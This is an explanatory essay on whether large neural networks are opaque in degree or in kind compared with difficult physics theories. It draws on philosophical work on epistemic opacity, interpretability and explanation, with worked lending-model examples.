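# Is an opaque AI model harder to understand than a difficult theory in degree or in kind?

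## What is being compared when a hard theory is set beside an opaque model?

An AI model is opaque when people cannot grasp how it works even though they can inspect every number inside it. Most AI systems are neural networks, which are programs that turn an input (a photograph, a question, a loan application) into an output through millions or billions of small arithmetical steps. Large networks are opaque in this sense. A hard scientific theory, such as particle physics, can take years to learn, but physicists do learn it and explain it to one another. Nobody can yet explain a whole large network in the same way. A network may just be a harder subject than physics, or it may be the sort of thing a person cannot come to understand at all.

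### The physicist and the lender

A parable from an online forum is meant to show that the contrast is mostly an illusion. A layman asks a physicist why physicists believe in the Higgs boson, a particle whose discovery they announced in 2012. The physicist can give a press-conference answer (the theory had a gap, and the experiments filled it), but from this the layman learns mainly that the physicist is confident. So he asks for a quantitative answer, from which he could see how the data would have had to differ for the claim to fail. To follow that answer, he must first spend between 6 and 20 years learning quantum mechanics, the statistics of the experiments and the Standard Model, which is the theory of the known particles and of every force except gravity.

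In the parable, a bank's model recommends lending a man called Steve at most $14,200. Its inputs include his transactions, his browsing, his taste in music and twenty years of video of him walking into the bank. An honest explanation of the figure would have to cover the 314,667,344,401 parameters that played a significant role in it, and how they relate to another 696,333,744,001. Someone might learn to explain it in 10 or 20 years by more or less becoming an automated risk analyst, but only others who had done the same would understand the explanation. The parable's author concludes that the model is no less explainable than the physicist. When non-specialists say that "we" understand physics, they mean that some tens of thousands of specialists say they understand it.

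One reader objected that a physicist can offer a fuzzy sketch that leaves out important detail, which seems different from needing "33 million terms" before there is any transparency. The reader called the difference quantitative, a surprising concession because an explanation that gives some understanding at every stage and one that gives none until the end are not obviously on the same scale. Someone else replied that the objection wrongly assumes the layman's sketch contains any information.

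A third reader tried the experiment by reading Wikipedia's article on the Higgs boson for a minute and a half, learned only that it gives some particles mass, and conceded the parable's point. That concession seems too generous. A person who knows even this much can answer a question about the physics: without the Higgs field, some particles that have mass would have none. The answer is crude, but it is more than a report of somebody's confidence. Another reader noticed that the parable's physicist tells the layman to master general relativity, which has very little to do with the Higgs boson. It is hard to imagine a bystander catching the equivalent mistake in an account of Steve's loan.

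The "10 or 20 years" for the lending model is also questionable. Reading its 314 billion parameters at one a second, without sleep, would take almost ten thousand years. A learner could finish in twenty only if the model can be divided into parts that can be mastered while skipping most of the numbers. The parable's author admits to assuming this, and imagines a hundred or so smaller models, each somewhat explainable. Much of the parity with physics depends on that assumption. The objector's 33 million terms would take just over a year to read at the same pace, which is less time than a physics degree takes, but it is unclear whether the reader would understand anything by the end.

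### What training leaves behind

A model's parameters are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. *HAMLET*, an account of a network trained on MIT's graduate theses, contrasts machine learning with ordinary software, in which programmers write the rules. In machine learning, they instead write a structure that the software can use to create its own rules, and then train it on examples.

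A lending model with a single parameter, *a*, shows how training sets a model's values. It predicts a borrower's chance of default by multiplying *a* by the number of payments the borrower has missed. Suppose *a* starts at 0.1, and the first borrower in the training data missed three payments and defaulted. The model predicts 0.3 and the right answer is 1, so the prediction is 0.7 too low. The training program raises *a* in proportion to the error and the input. With a step size of 0.01, the change is 0.01 × 0.7 × 3 = 0.021, and *a* becomes 0.121. The next borrower missed two payments and repaid. The model now predicts 0.242 and the right answer is 0, so the program lowers *a* to about 0.1162. Training a real network adjusts all its parameters together in this way, over millions or billions of examples, and nobody chooses any of the final values.

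The software developer Willison reproduces on his weblog a comparison between training a neural network and compiling, the step that converts a programmer's readable source code into the instructions a machine runs. In this comparison, the data and the bare architecture are the source code, and training compiles them into the finished network. This partly explains how something can be fully visible and still baffling. Anyone can open a compiled program and look at every instruction, but the names and comments that explained each part's purpose are usually gone, and for a network nobody ever wrote them.

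Running the two borrowers through in the opposite order leaves the parameter at about 0.1174 instead of 0.1162. The gap is tiny, but it shows that the parameter depends on the order of the records as well as their content. In a model with billions of parameters, each adjustment depends on the values of all the others at that moment, and experts can no longer tell by inspection how the training data led to the parameters, a condition called *training-opacity*. A bank that sets its parameter by counting (of past borrowers with a missed payment, 30 per cent defaulted) avoids this, because anyone with the records can redo the count in any order and get the same result.

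A model has *inference-opacity* when experts cannot tell, by inspecting it, why it gives a certain output for a certain input. The one-parameter model does not have it, because if a borrower asks why the risk came out at 0.35, a clerk can point to the three missed payments and the multiplication, even if the history of *a* is unclear. For Steve's $14,200, the clerk could print out every multiplication and still have no reason to give him. Philosophers have several accounts of what this opacity is. Many writers attribute it to size, and Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, warns that explaining models may become intractable as they grow.

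Under these two definitions, the parable seems to compare different kinds of question. The layman asks why physicists believe in a particle, which is a question about how data led to a theory, while Steve asks why a finished model gave one output. The matching question in physics would be something like why the theory predicts that a Higgs boson will most often decay into a pair of bottom quarks. A physicist can answer that in a sentence or two: the Higgs couples more strongly to heavier particles, and the bottom quark is the heaviest particle it has enough mass to produce in pairs. The parable's author could fairly reply that "couples" means nothing to someone who hasn't spent years studying physics. But the answer is short for those who have, and nobody has shown that an automated risk analyst's answer about Steve would be short even for experts.

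Much of the difficulty comes from *interactions*, cases where the effect of one input or parameter depends on the value of another. A bank's fraud model may flag a $340 cash withdrawal on a Monday but not on a Tuesday, so the effect of the amount depends on the day. Similarly, if a network multiplies an input by one parameter and the result by another, doubling one parameter changes nothing when the other is zero. Because of interactions, we can't understand a model just by studying each part separately and adding up the findings. Combinations matter too, and a hundred inputs already make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Physics is also full of interactions, but one short rule often covers an enormous number of them.

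### What counts as an explanation

Suppose the fraud model flags every withdrawal above $300 on a Monday and nothing else. The explanation "it flags large withdrawals" is right only on Mondays. A *faithful explanation* agrees with what the model does, and it is completely faithful if it agrees on every input, as "it flags withdrawals above $300 on Mondays" does. In a thesis on explaining AI models, Rizzo defines faithfulness as "the truthfulness of an explanation to a model's actual reasoning". This definition may be stricter, since two programs can produce the same output for every input through different steps.

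If the bank tells a customer that it blocked her card because she took out $340 on a Monday, she has a *local explanation*, an account of one output. The rule about Mondays is a *global explanation*, an account of the model's behaviour on all inputs. The terms "explainability" and "interpretability" don't mark this distinction consistently. *Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions*, a paper on lending decisions, uses "explainability" for explaining a prediction and "interpretability" for explaining the whole model. The physicist Rikab Gambhir uses the words differently in *Interpreting “Interpretability” In ML and Physics* (2025). He calls a model interpretable if a person can understand what it is and can easily reproduce or approximate it, and explainable if a person can connect it to what they already know. Two people who disagree about whether a network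 is "explainable" may just mean different things by the word.

Local explanations are usually easier to get than global ones, so one way to build a global explanation is to combine local ones. Jung and Bracke (2019) did this for mortgage risk on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog. They averaged the drivers behind thousands of individual cases and compared a complex model with a simpler one. The key drivers were very similar, with a few exceptions such as the importance of the interest rate. That is some evidence that a complicated model need not work in an exotic way. But a plain average shows interactions poorly. If a long mortgage term raised the predicted risk for older borrowers and lowered it by the same amount for younger ones, its average effect could be zero, and the summary would omit it even though it affected every borrower's prediction.

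### Seeing a model and understanding it

Gambhir starts from a position close to the parable's. He takes it as an axiom that machine-learning models are no different from ordinary physical ones "except in size and scope", because both are functions with parameters that people fit to data. He then compares two models of gravity. One is a neural network with a great many parameters. The other is Newton's law, F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r², which gives the force F between two bodies from their masses m₁ and m₂, the distance r between them and a single parameter, G.

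The network is more flexible than Newton's law, and it could fit observations that the law gets wrong and that need Einstein's theory. But anyone who can read Newton's formula knows, without computing an orbit, that the force falls to a quarter if the distance doubles. They can also see that a small error in G changes every force in proportion and leaves closed orbits closed, and that the formula stops making sense as the distance goes to zero. With the network, a person has to run each case and learns only about that case. For Gambhir, the practical value of understanding is that physicists who know what a model is can make guarantees about it.

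Gambhir's other examples help to distinguish several things that the word "transparent" can mean. One is access to a system's code and parameters. Gambhir cannot say what function a company's proprietary language model computes, because he cannot see its code or parameters. But he also calls a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose output looks random, barely interpretable, even though he can see all of its code. A person who can see all of a network's parameters may likewise find it barely interpretable.

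Being able to work through a model by hand is also different from understanding it. A child can use a lookup table, which lists an answer for each input, but the table contains no reason for any of its answers. By contrast, Gambhir rates the Standard Model very interpretable while admitting that he doesn't know how to do the giant integrals, because he can get fast approximations through stories about "virtual particles". The parable's author argues that Schrödinger's equation, the central equation of quantum mechanics, is short only as a work of art and that solving a real problem with it takes billions of computations. That is often true, and it shows that physicists can't work through their theory by hand either, but not that they can't answer questions about it.

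Those are the questions Steve would ask: *why* did the model arrive at this figure, and *what if* something about him had been different? Some of them can be answered without access to the model's inner workings. Esposito (2023), in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's idea of communication to argue that explainability does not necessarily require transparency. A bank could rerun Steve's application with two fewer missed payments and tell him that his limit would have been higher, without looking at a single parameter. But each rerun answers only one "what if". A bank that wants to know whether the model would lend any applicant a ruinous sum cannot rerun every possible application. It needs to know something general about the model, of the kind that can be read directly from Newton's formula.

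That sort of general question usually falls to an overseer, the person responsible for judging, correcting or stopping an AI system. The difference is one of degree if a realistic amount of additional study, time or computing would let people answer it for a large network as physicists answer it for their theories. In that case, a bank can train specialists in its models much as universities train physicists, and a regulator can reasonably tell the bank to wait until it has some. If the difference is one of kind, no such training will produce those specialists. An overseer who insists on a full explanation will then wait forever, while one who accepts whatever explanation is available may approve Steve's loan, and a million others, for reasons unrelated to how the model works.

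## What would make the difference one of kind?

The claim that nobody can explain a network may mean that nobody has done so yet, or that no human ever will. Philosophers had already separated these two claims for computer simulations, which pose a similar difficulty. A climate simulation may perform trillions of calculations between its starting data and its forecast, and no scientist can check them all. Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009) supplied the definitions that many later writers on AI have borrowed.

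In these definitions, a process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if they do not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements (roughly, the steps that bear on whether to believe the result). It is *essentially* opaque to them if their nature makes it impossible to know all of those elements. A company's software is opaque to a programmer who has just joined, but they may learn those elements after a few months of reading. They could never learn them all by reading if the software were essentially opaque to human beings.

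### Opaque to whom?

Both definitions mention a knower, so "this network is opaque" is incomplete until we say to whom. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif distinguishes differences between individuals, in what they have learned and what they want to find out, from differences between kinds of knower, in how much information they can process and how complex it can be. Essential opacity concerns the limits of a kind of knower, and Humphreys takes seriously the prospect of machines doing science that people cannot follow. A network could be essentially opaque to every human but clear to another machine.

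When a regulator examines a bank's model, it is less obvious whether the relevant knower is the regulator alone or the regulator together with their tools. A regulator with a data centre can investigate a network in ways that one with a pencil cannot, just as a person with a crane can lift the box. If the tools count as part of the knower, some barriers that look essential depend on the regulator's budget instead.

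Ordinary opacity is very common, because by definition something is opaque to anyone who doesn't know *all* of its relevant elements. The thousands of physicists who found the Higgs boson divided the work among themselves, so the discovery was presumably opaque to each of them. The definition puts a physicist who has checked every step but one in the same category as a passer-by who has checked none. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees, which seems to describe these two people better.

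Essential opacity looks more like a yes-or-no matter because it concerns what is impossible to know, though Humphreys means impossible in practice and concedes that new mathematics could remove a simulation's opacity. For example, adding up the whole numbers from one to a million by hand takes about a million steps, more than most people could check, but the formula N × (N + 1) / 2 gives the answer, 500,000,500,000, in one line. The formula doesn't change human nature or the number of additions, but nobody needs to know about the additions any more. Anyone who calls a network essentially opaque is therefore assuming that no such shortcut exists or that people will never find it.

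Which elements are relevant also depends on what a person wants to use the result for. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, describes mathematicians who trained a network to predict an algebraic property of knots from their geometry. The network was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. The mathematicians then measured which geometric quantities most affected its predictions, found three, and used them to form a conjecture. The network's workings are irrelevant to whether such a conjecture is true, because a proof can be checked without reference to the network. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, likewise think that astronomers can rely on opaque methods where other methods independently check the results. A person whose bank uses an opaque model to refule them a loan usually has no such check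 on the decision.

### What people can do with a model

A more practical approach is to list what a person might be able to do with a model. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model *simulatable* if a person can contemplate the whole model at once. In practice, they could use the inputs and parameters to work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time.

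Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective but thinks disagreement about it can span only several orders of magnitude. At one calculation a second, a limit of one minute allows 60 calculations, and a limit of a forty-year working life, at 2,000 hours a year, allows 288 million. The boundary is vague, but the parable's lending model is far beyond it, since just reading the model at that pace would take almost ten thousand years.

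A large model can also need little work to make one prediction. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree twenty questions deep can have 1,048,576 end points, yet a clerk can trace any one applicant through it in twenty steps. The clerk can easily give a local explanation but may have no idea what the tree does in general.

Lipton's other main notion is *decomposability*, which a model has if each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense by itself. A linear model, which multiplies each input by a parameter and adds up the results, usually fits this definition well because each parameter seems to give the importance of one input. Lipton warns against taking the parameters at face value, since in a model of flu risk, the parameter for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.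 He also points out that a linear model with enough inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Both of his notions come in degrees, because models differ in how many steps they take to work through and how many of their parts make sense.

Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what a person knows about a program. Its opening example is the Large Hadron Collider, whose detectors register some 600 million collisions a second. Software discards all but about 100 of them. Physicists have considered letting neural networks do the sorting, which some of their colleagues called "a nightmare". *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the rule by which the software decides what to keep. *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that rule, and *run* transparency is knowledge of what happened when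 the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data.

A trained network can do quite well on the last of Creel's three levels of transparency, since engineers can record every number it computes. Duede thinks it lacks the other two, because nobody can state the rule that training produced, or therefore say how the parameters carry it out. The levels are partly independent, and a person can have each to some degree. Functional opacity also occurs outside machine learning. People write climate models by hand, but they patch them so often, with fixes that have no basis in theory, that nobody may know exactly which algorithm the finished program carries out. Creel also criticises Humphreys for citing speed as a source of opacity, because even a pocket calculator works too fast for anyone to watch, yet a person can examine the calculation afterwards.

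The differences so far are of degree, but Zerilli claims in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that there is also one of kind. Every program that runs is *tractable*, meaning that its operations can be calculated exactly. A model is *intelligible* if an expert can inspect its workings piece by piece, and *fathomable* if a person can take them in all at once. Tractability doesn't distinguish between models because they all have it, and fathomability decreases gradually as a model grows. Zerilli therefore locates the difference of kind in intelligibility. On this account, a huge linear model is hard to follow only because human attention and working memory are limited, whereas a deep network is opaque in a "categorically different" way because its inputs interact so much.

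The grounds for this conclusion don't seem to fully support it. Zerilli says that networks are in a sense opaque in principle because it is "practically impossible" to disentangle their interactions, but a better method might make this possible. The boundary is also hard to locate. Zerilli counts random forests as intelligible, even though they combine the votes of many decision trees and are full of interactions. Duede adopts Zerilli's terms but treats intelligibility as a matter of degree. Zerilli also groups human beings with deep networks, so if the difference is one of kind, physicists differ in kind from the theories of physics too.

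Zerilli borrows an idea from the vision scientist David Marr that could support a difference in kind. Marr wrote in 1977 of problems that many processes solve by acting together, "whose interaction is its own simplest description". If a network is like that, nobody can summarise it without leaving something out. But interactions alone don't show that a network is like that, since physics is full of them too.

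### Explained, but not understood

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) think that much of this worry rests on a confusion, because networks are already explainable. Their example is a network that sorts mammograms into four classes by breast density. In a clinic, it agreed with expert assessments 90 per cent of the time. They apply each of four standard accounts of scientific explanation to this network.

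On Carl Hempel's *deductive-nomological* account, to explain an event is to deduce it from facts and at least one law. For example, we can explain why a steel ball rolled across a table from the fact that somebody brought a magnet near it and the law that magnets attract iron. For the mammogram network, the premises would list the weight of every connection and the value of every pixel in the image, and the conclusion would be that the network classifies the tissue as dense. Hempel's *inductive-statistical* account requires only that the premises make the event probable, and Erasmus and colleagues use it to explain the network's accuracy from its training. On Wesley Salmon's *causal-mechanical* account, an explanation traces the causal processes that lead to an event, which here would be signals passing from layer to layer. A *new mechanist* explanation describes the parts of a system and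 how their activities regularly produce a result.

They then argue that added complexity cannot turn an explanation into something else. Suppose a conclusion follows from a law L and some facts E. If a scientist replaces L with a thousand smaller laws that together entail L, the conclusion still follows. The mammogram network has around 11 million parameters, but a deduction with 11 million premises is as valid as one with two. Complexity can prevent understanding, which depends partly on the person, but in their view people can have explanations of things they don't understand.

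Páez replies in *Axe the X in XAI* (XAI is short for "explainable AI") that this thesis is "either trivial or false". It is trivial if the explanation is just whatever produced the output, since something always did. It is false if it means that somebody can always give a true description of that cause.

Páez's arguments for the second half of that charge are uneven. One is that Hempel required laws of a general form, while a list of weights states particular facts about one artefact. This is partly right, since Newton's law covers both apples and moons, whereas nobody can reuse a mammogram network's weights to judge a loan. But the weights do cover every image the network could be given, and Páez says elsewhere in the same chapter that a trained model is "akin to a law of nature". Another argument is that nobody can verify the weights, because many different settings would predict equally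 well. This seems mistaken, because the hospital has a file containing the weights it uses, even if the training data don't single out one setting.

Páez is more convincing about the other accounts. The nodes of a network pass numbers to one another, so talk of causal processes is only an analogy, and Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, also interprets explanations of such models in non-causal terms. One could appeal to the chip, where voltages do cause other voltages, but that explanation would be even longer. As for the statistical account, a network's record of agreeing with radiologists may be a reason to trust it, but that record doesn't explain why the network put a patient in one class and not another. Páez also notes that all four accounts are about single events, so even if they succeed, they give local explanations, and an overseer usually wants to know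 what the model does in general.

Once we distinguish explanation from understanding, Erasmus and colleagues seem to be right that the deduction exists. It is completely faithful because it repeats the network's own computation. But this doesn't help show that networks are like physics. Every roll of a die is explainable by the same standard, and we can't use a standard that everything meets to distinguish a difference of degree from one of kind.

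The remaining question is about understanding, which Páez treats as success in using what one knows. On this view, a person understands a system to the extent that she can say what would happen if something were different, or can repair, improve or game the system. Such understanding comes in degrees, and researchers can test it. Emily Sullivan adds that it depends on how well scientists have linked a model to the world. Erasmus and colleagues cite a similar criterion from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Newton's law meets this criterion, as Gambhir's comparison showed, but the deduction with 11 million premises yields only one classification, and the next patient requires a new deduction.

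### When more is different

Another argument for a difference of kind is based on the number of parts. In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist P. W. Anderson argued that knowing the laws that govern a thing's parts doesn't let anyone work out how a great many of them will behave together. New properties appear at each larger scale, and scientists need new concepts for them. In a molecule of ammonia, for example, a nitrogen atom sits to one side of three hydrogen atoms and flips to the other side tens of billions of times a second. A sugar molecule obeys the same laws but is so much bigger that it never flips into its mirror image in any realistic time, so sugar, unlike ammonia, comes in left-handed and right-handed forms.

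A lending model that a clerk can explain when it has one parameter may become something different in kind at 300 billion, but that alone would not make it harder to understand. Chemists find the handedness of large molecules much easier to grasp than the flipping of small ones. The new quality led them to form a new concept, which made large molecules easier to think about.

The missing concept can take a long time to find. Superconductivity is the flow of current without resistance in some very cold metals. Physicists had the quantum mechanics they needed to explain it by the late 1920s, but they didn't explain it until 1957, when John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer worked out how electrons pair up. In 1950, someone could easily have mistaken the lack of that concept for a limit of the human mind.

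Humphreys makes a related point about simulations, citing a remark by the physicist Steven Weinberg. Someone who tracked every molecule in a glass of water would have a mountain of computer tape and would still have to find the temperature and turbulence in it. The glass contains about 8 × 10²⁴ molecules, vastly more than the number of parameters in any network, but people understand a glass of water fairly well. The large number of molecules even helps. A single temperature can stand in for so much detail because, when many parts vary independently, the random variation in their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of parts. With 100 parts, the variation is a tenth of what it is for one, and with 10²⁴ it is a trillionth.

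Swapping two water molecules changes nothing that anyone cares about, but swapping two of a network's parameters generally changes its outputs, because training has adjusted each parameter to fit the rest. Averaging over the parameters might therefore discard exactly what matters. Anderson's argument shows that people will probably need new concepts to understand large networks, and the history of physics shows that such concepts can be very successful, but neither guarantees that they exist for a particular network.

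### Closed minds and universal explainers

Even if the concepts exist, human beings might be unable to form them. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a theory if the mind's ways of forming concepts cannot extend to an understanding of that theory. He thinks consciousness has a natural explanation to which human minds are closed. Noam Chomsky similarly separates problems, which people may be able to solve, from mysteries, which they can't. A rat can learn many mazes, but it will never learn one in which it must turn right at every prime-numbered junction, no matter how much time it spends there.

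The physicist David Deutsch rejects all this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). With enough time and memory, a universal computer can carry out any computation that another computer can, and so can a person with a pencil and enough paper. People can also create explanations that go beyond the ideas they were born with. Deutsch concludes that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that anyone can explain. Other minds might be faster or have more memory, but people can make up for both with technology. Deutsch thinks that believing some things are explicable but forever beyond us is close to believing in the supernatural.

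The doubtful step in Deutsch's argument is the one from computing to understanding. A person could carry out by hand every calculation of a mind far cleverer than her own and have no idea what it was thinking, just as a clerk could work through a network's calculations without understanding them. So Deutsch needs the further claim that people can always create the missing concepts, and the universality of computers doesn't prove it. The case for closure also has a weakness. Its supporters can't give an example of a truth that humans are unable to grasp, so they rely on a comparison with rats, which can't grasp prime numbers but, unlike humans, have never written down a question about them either.

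For networks, the case for closure seems weaker than it is for consciousness. People designed the arithmetic, and a schoolchild could do each step. Only the higher-level concepts could be out of reach, and nobody can know whether they are before looking for them. But Deutsch's optimism doesn't help an overseer much either, because "given time and memory" ignores the limits on both. A universal explainer could in principle understand an explanation that takes a million years to read, but that explanation would be useless to someone waiting for a loan. Even if Deutsch is right about human minds, there could be a gap between people and networks that no realistic amount of study or computing would close, and for oversight that would be a difference of kind.

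### Is the demand for rules a mistake?

In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2024; English version 2026), Demichelis argues that people who look for the rules behind a network are confused about what they want. Nobody could write down rules for telling a cat from a dog, so engineers turned to networks and showed them examples instead. Ludwig Wittgenstein held that people learn words in much the same way, through use. A rule for using a word would need another rule for how to apply it, and so on without end.

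Demichelis adds a puzzle from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a stranger say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit, and can't tell whether the word means the rabbit, its ears or its posture. Similarly, an image classifier whose training photographs showed wolves only in snow may attach the word "wolf" to the snow. Demichelis concludes that it is "nonsensical" to seek rules behind something that doesn't work by rules.

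That doesn't follow. Newton's law describes how planets move, even though planets don't consult it. A rule may likewise describe the behavior of a network that learned from examples. In Demichelis's own example, the classifier calls a picture a wolf if there is snow in it, and an overseer would very much want to know that rule. Wittgenstein's regress is also about what makes the use of a word *correct*, whereas the overseer wants to know what the machine will *do*, which its parameters determine without anyone having to interpret them.

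Part of the argument is sound. If people's use of "cat" follows no short definition, a network that uses the word as they do won't follow one either, and failing to find one wouldn't make the network any stranger than a person. Demichelis also recalls Jorge Luis Borges's story of a map as large as the empire it shows, which later generations found useless. An explanation has to contain less than the thing it explains, and we may not be able to leave much out of a network and still describe it accurately.

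### Four tests

Several separate obstacles could keep more study, time or computing from closing the gap, and each suggests a question to ask about a model.

1. Does the model exceed what a person can hold in mind? Large networks plainly do, but so does the whole of particle physics, which physicists manage by taking notes and dividing the work. A yes would suggest a difference of kind only if something about networks (Anders Søgaard has examined size and several other candidates) prevented people from doing the same.

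2. Is there no much shorter faithful description? If there is none, the model is its own simplest description, in Marr's sense, and no amount of study will yield a faithful summary. People would have to settle for an account that is sometimes wrong.

3. Does the cost of finding an explanation outgrow any budget? A short description may exist and still be out of reach, like the key to a good cipher. If the cost of the search doubles with every input the model has, a thousand times more computing pays for only about ten more inputs.

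4. Do higher-level concepts fail to capture the behaviour? Temperature and pressure answer most of the questions that people ask about water, although they leave out nearly everything about the molecules. If people can find concepts that do as much for a network, an overseer could answer general questions about it even if it were enormous and had no short description that was right on every input. If they can't, the overseer is left to run the model one case at a time.

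## Does size alone make a model opaque?

A large network has far more parameters than anyone can hold in mind, but it also differs from an easily understood model in other ways, any of which might be why people can't follow it. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, considers five properties that writers have blamed for opacity. Networks are large. They are *continuous*, meaning they pass on quantities such as 0.37 and not just a yes or a no. They are *nonlinear*, so doubling an input need not double its effect. They are *instrumental*, meaning they rely on intermediate quantities that nobody has given a meaning. And their training is *incremental*, because it adjusts them on small batches of examples in a particular order.

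Søgaard's test is to start with a transparent model, add one property, and see whether the model becomes opaque. If it does, that property is enough to cause opacity by itself. Søgaard rejects the reverse test, which removes one property from a network to see whether the network becomes clear, because opacity may have more than one source. A book that is hard to read because of both its subject and its long sentences will still be hard after an editor shortens the sentences.

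### Adding one property at a time

The two transparent models are a small decision tree and a *Naive Bayes classifier*, which treats each fact about a case as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose a fifth of a bank's past borrowers defaulted, so the odds of default are 0.25 to 1. Missed payments were three times as common among the defaulters as among the people who repaid, and recent job changes were twice as common. For a new borrower with both, the classifier calculates odds of 0.25 × 3 × 2 = 1.5 to 1, or a 60 per cent chance of default. The method is naive because it counts both facts in full, even if people often miss payments because they have changed jobs.

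This classifier works with continuous quantities, and people find small classifiers of this kind transparent, so continuity alone doesn't make a model opaque. Small decision trees show that nonlinearity alone doesn't either. One of Søgaard's trees puts red cylinders and blue boxes in one class, and red boxes and blue cylinders in the other. Knowing only the colour or only the shape doesn't help at all, so no linear model can express the rule, but a child could apply it. Søgaard takes such cases to show that Zerilli was wrong to tie intelligibility to linearity.

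For instrumentality, Søgaard uses the example of mass, which is volume multiplied by density. A decision tree that tests an object's mass is no more opaque than one that tests its volume. This conclusion seems less secure than the others. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) describes a common but contested view that a network's nodes tend to respond to jumbled combinations of features, and that some of its parameters may have no meaning. Unlike mass, a combination such as 0.7 × age − 1.3 × income has no name and doesn't appear in many other laws. Søgaard answers that such combinations are hard to grasp only when they have many ingredients, which would again make size the source of the difficulty. That seems right for two ingredients, since a clerk can at least state what went into the number and what would change it.

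Incrementality can affect a model's training-opacity but not its inference-opacity. Before training, engineers usually set a network's parameters at random, and by an enormous coincidence they could draw exactly the values that another network reached through training. The two networks would then be equally easy or hard to read, despite their different histories. Incrementality can affect training-opacity even in a network with two parameters, because their values depend on the order of the training examples. Some incremental methods don't depend on order, such as ID5R, which builds a decision tree one example at a time but guarantees the same tree in any order.

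Søgaard argues that size alone can make a model inference-opaque but not training-opaque. Nobody could keep track of every part of a Naive Bayes classifier or decision tree with millions of parts, but anyone with the records can still check any single number by recounting.

| Property added | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No |
| Continuity | No | No |
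| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Instrumentality | No | No |
| Incrementality | No | Yes, unless the method guarantees the same result in any order |

Testing the properties separately could miss their combined effect. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), for example, attributes a network's opacity largely to its many dimensions, its nonlinearity, and the partly random way training sets its parameters. Søgaard replies that other models, such as some random forests, are also instrumental and incremental, and that the small ones are transparent. His "bold empirical hypothesis" is that no small model is inference-opaque, though he admits he can't prove that size is the only source of this opacity.

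A formula that biologists use for animal populations seems to be a counterexample. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) discusses it for another purpose. The formula takes a number *x* between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and repeats. After ten rounds, a starting value of 0.51 gives about 0.530, while 0.52 gives about 0.996. The model has one parameter, the 4, and anyone can check the arithmetic, but it is hard to see from the formula why two such similar starting points end up so far apart. Perhaps Søgaard would count ten rounds as a kind of size, but then "size" would mean the amount of computation a model does, and the number of parameters is a poor guide to that.

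### A million terms that anyone can read

The hardest case for Søgaard is a Naive Bayes classifier with a million terms, which he maintains is opaque even though each term is as easy to read as "missed payments triple the odds" and none depends on the others. His example is a classifier that decides whether a film review is favourable. A 50-word review might contain four positive words and two negative ones, and a 100-word review eight and four. We can roughly explain the second verdict by listing these words and saying that the eight positive ones outweigh the four negative ones. As reviews get longer, the lists become too long for anyone to remember. Sometimes a few terms decide the verdict and a reader can ignore the rest, but this isn't guaranteed.

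The best objection is that such a model is only long. If a borrower asks what would have happened without the missed payments, a clerk can divide the odds by three and ignore the other 999,999 terms. A bank can also answer general questions, such as what the highest odds the model could ever give are, by picking the worse possibility for each term and multiplying the results. A thousand clerks with a thousand terms each could do this in a day.

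Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, respond to a critic, Prasetya, who argues that added complexity can spoil explanations that *unify*, or bring many facts under a few patterns. The million-term classifier also does well by this stricter standard, because it uses a single pattern a million times.

Decision trees raise a different difficulty for Søgaard, because a clerk can trace one case through a huge tree in a few steps. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) limits its trees to a depth of six to keep them readable, so one decision takes at most six questions and the whole tree has at most 63. Søgaard's definition of inference-opacity includes the words "in general". A huge tree is probably opaque if those words require a global explanation, but it isn't if a local explanation of whichever case comes up is enough.

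Søgaard's view has some support. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) examines three kinds of model that add up the effects of simple rules, fitted to five datasets. Each rule is readable, but many can apply to the same case. Sometimes two rules about the same inputs push in opposite directions, and then no single rule shows the inputs' overall effect. A refused borrower would likewise learn little from a list of a million factors, even if she understood every one. But her difficulty comes from the list's length and grows gradually with the model. The bank can still get answers to its general questions, however large the model becomes.

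### What interactions add

A model with only twenty inputs can be much harder to understand, because its inputs can interact. Twenty yes-or-no inputs form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 4,845 groups of four. In all, there are 1,048,555 possible interactions (2²⁰ groups, minus the empty one and the twenty single inputs), and each further input roughly doubles that number.

A model that set all of these independently would have about as many parameters as the million-term classifier, so size can't explain the difference between the two. In the classifier, a missed payment triples the odds for every borrower. In the twenty-input model, a missed payment could have a different effect for each of the 524,288 combinations of the other nineteen inputs. The bank could store the model as a table with one row for each kind of borrower, and a clerk could look up any row in seconds. But nobody could state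 in a sentence what missed payments do, and knowing their effect for one kind of borrower wouldn't help predict it for another.

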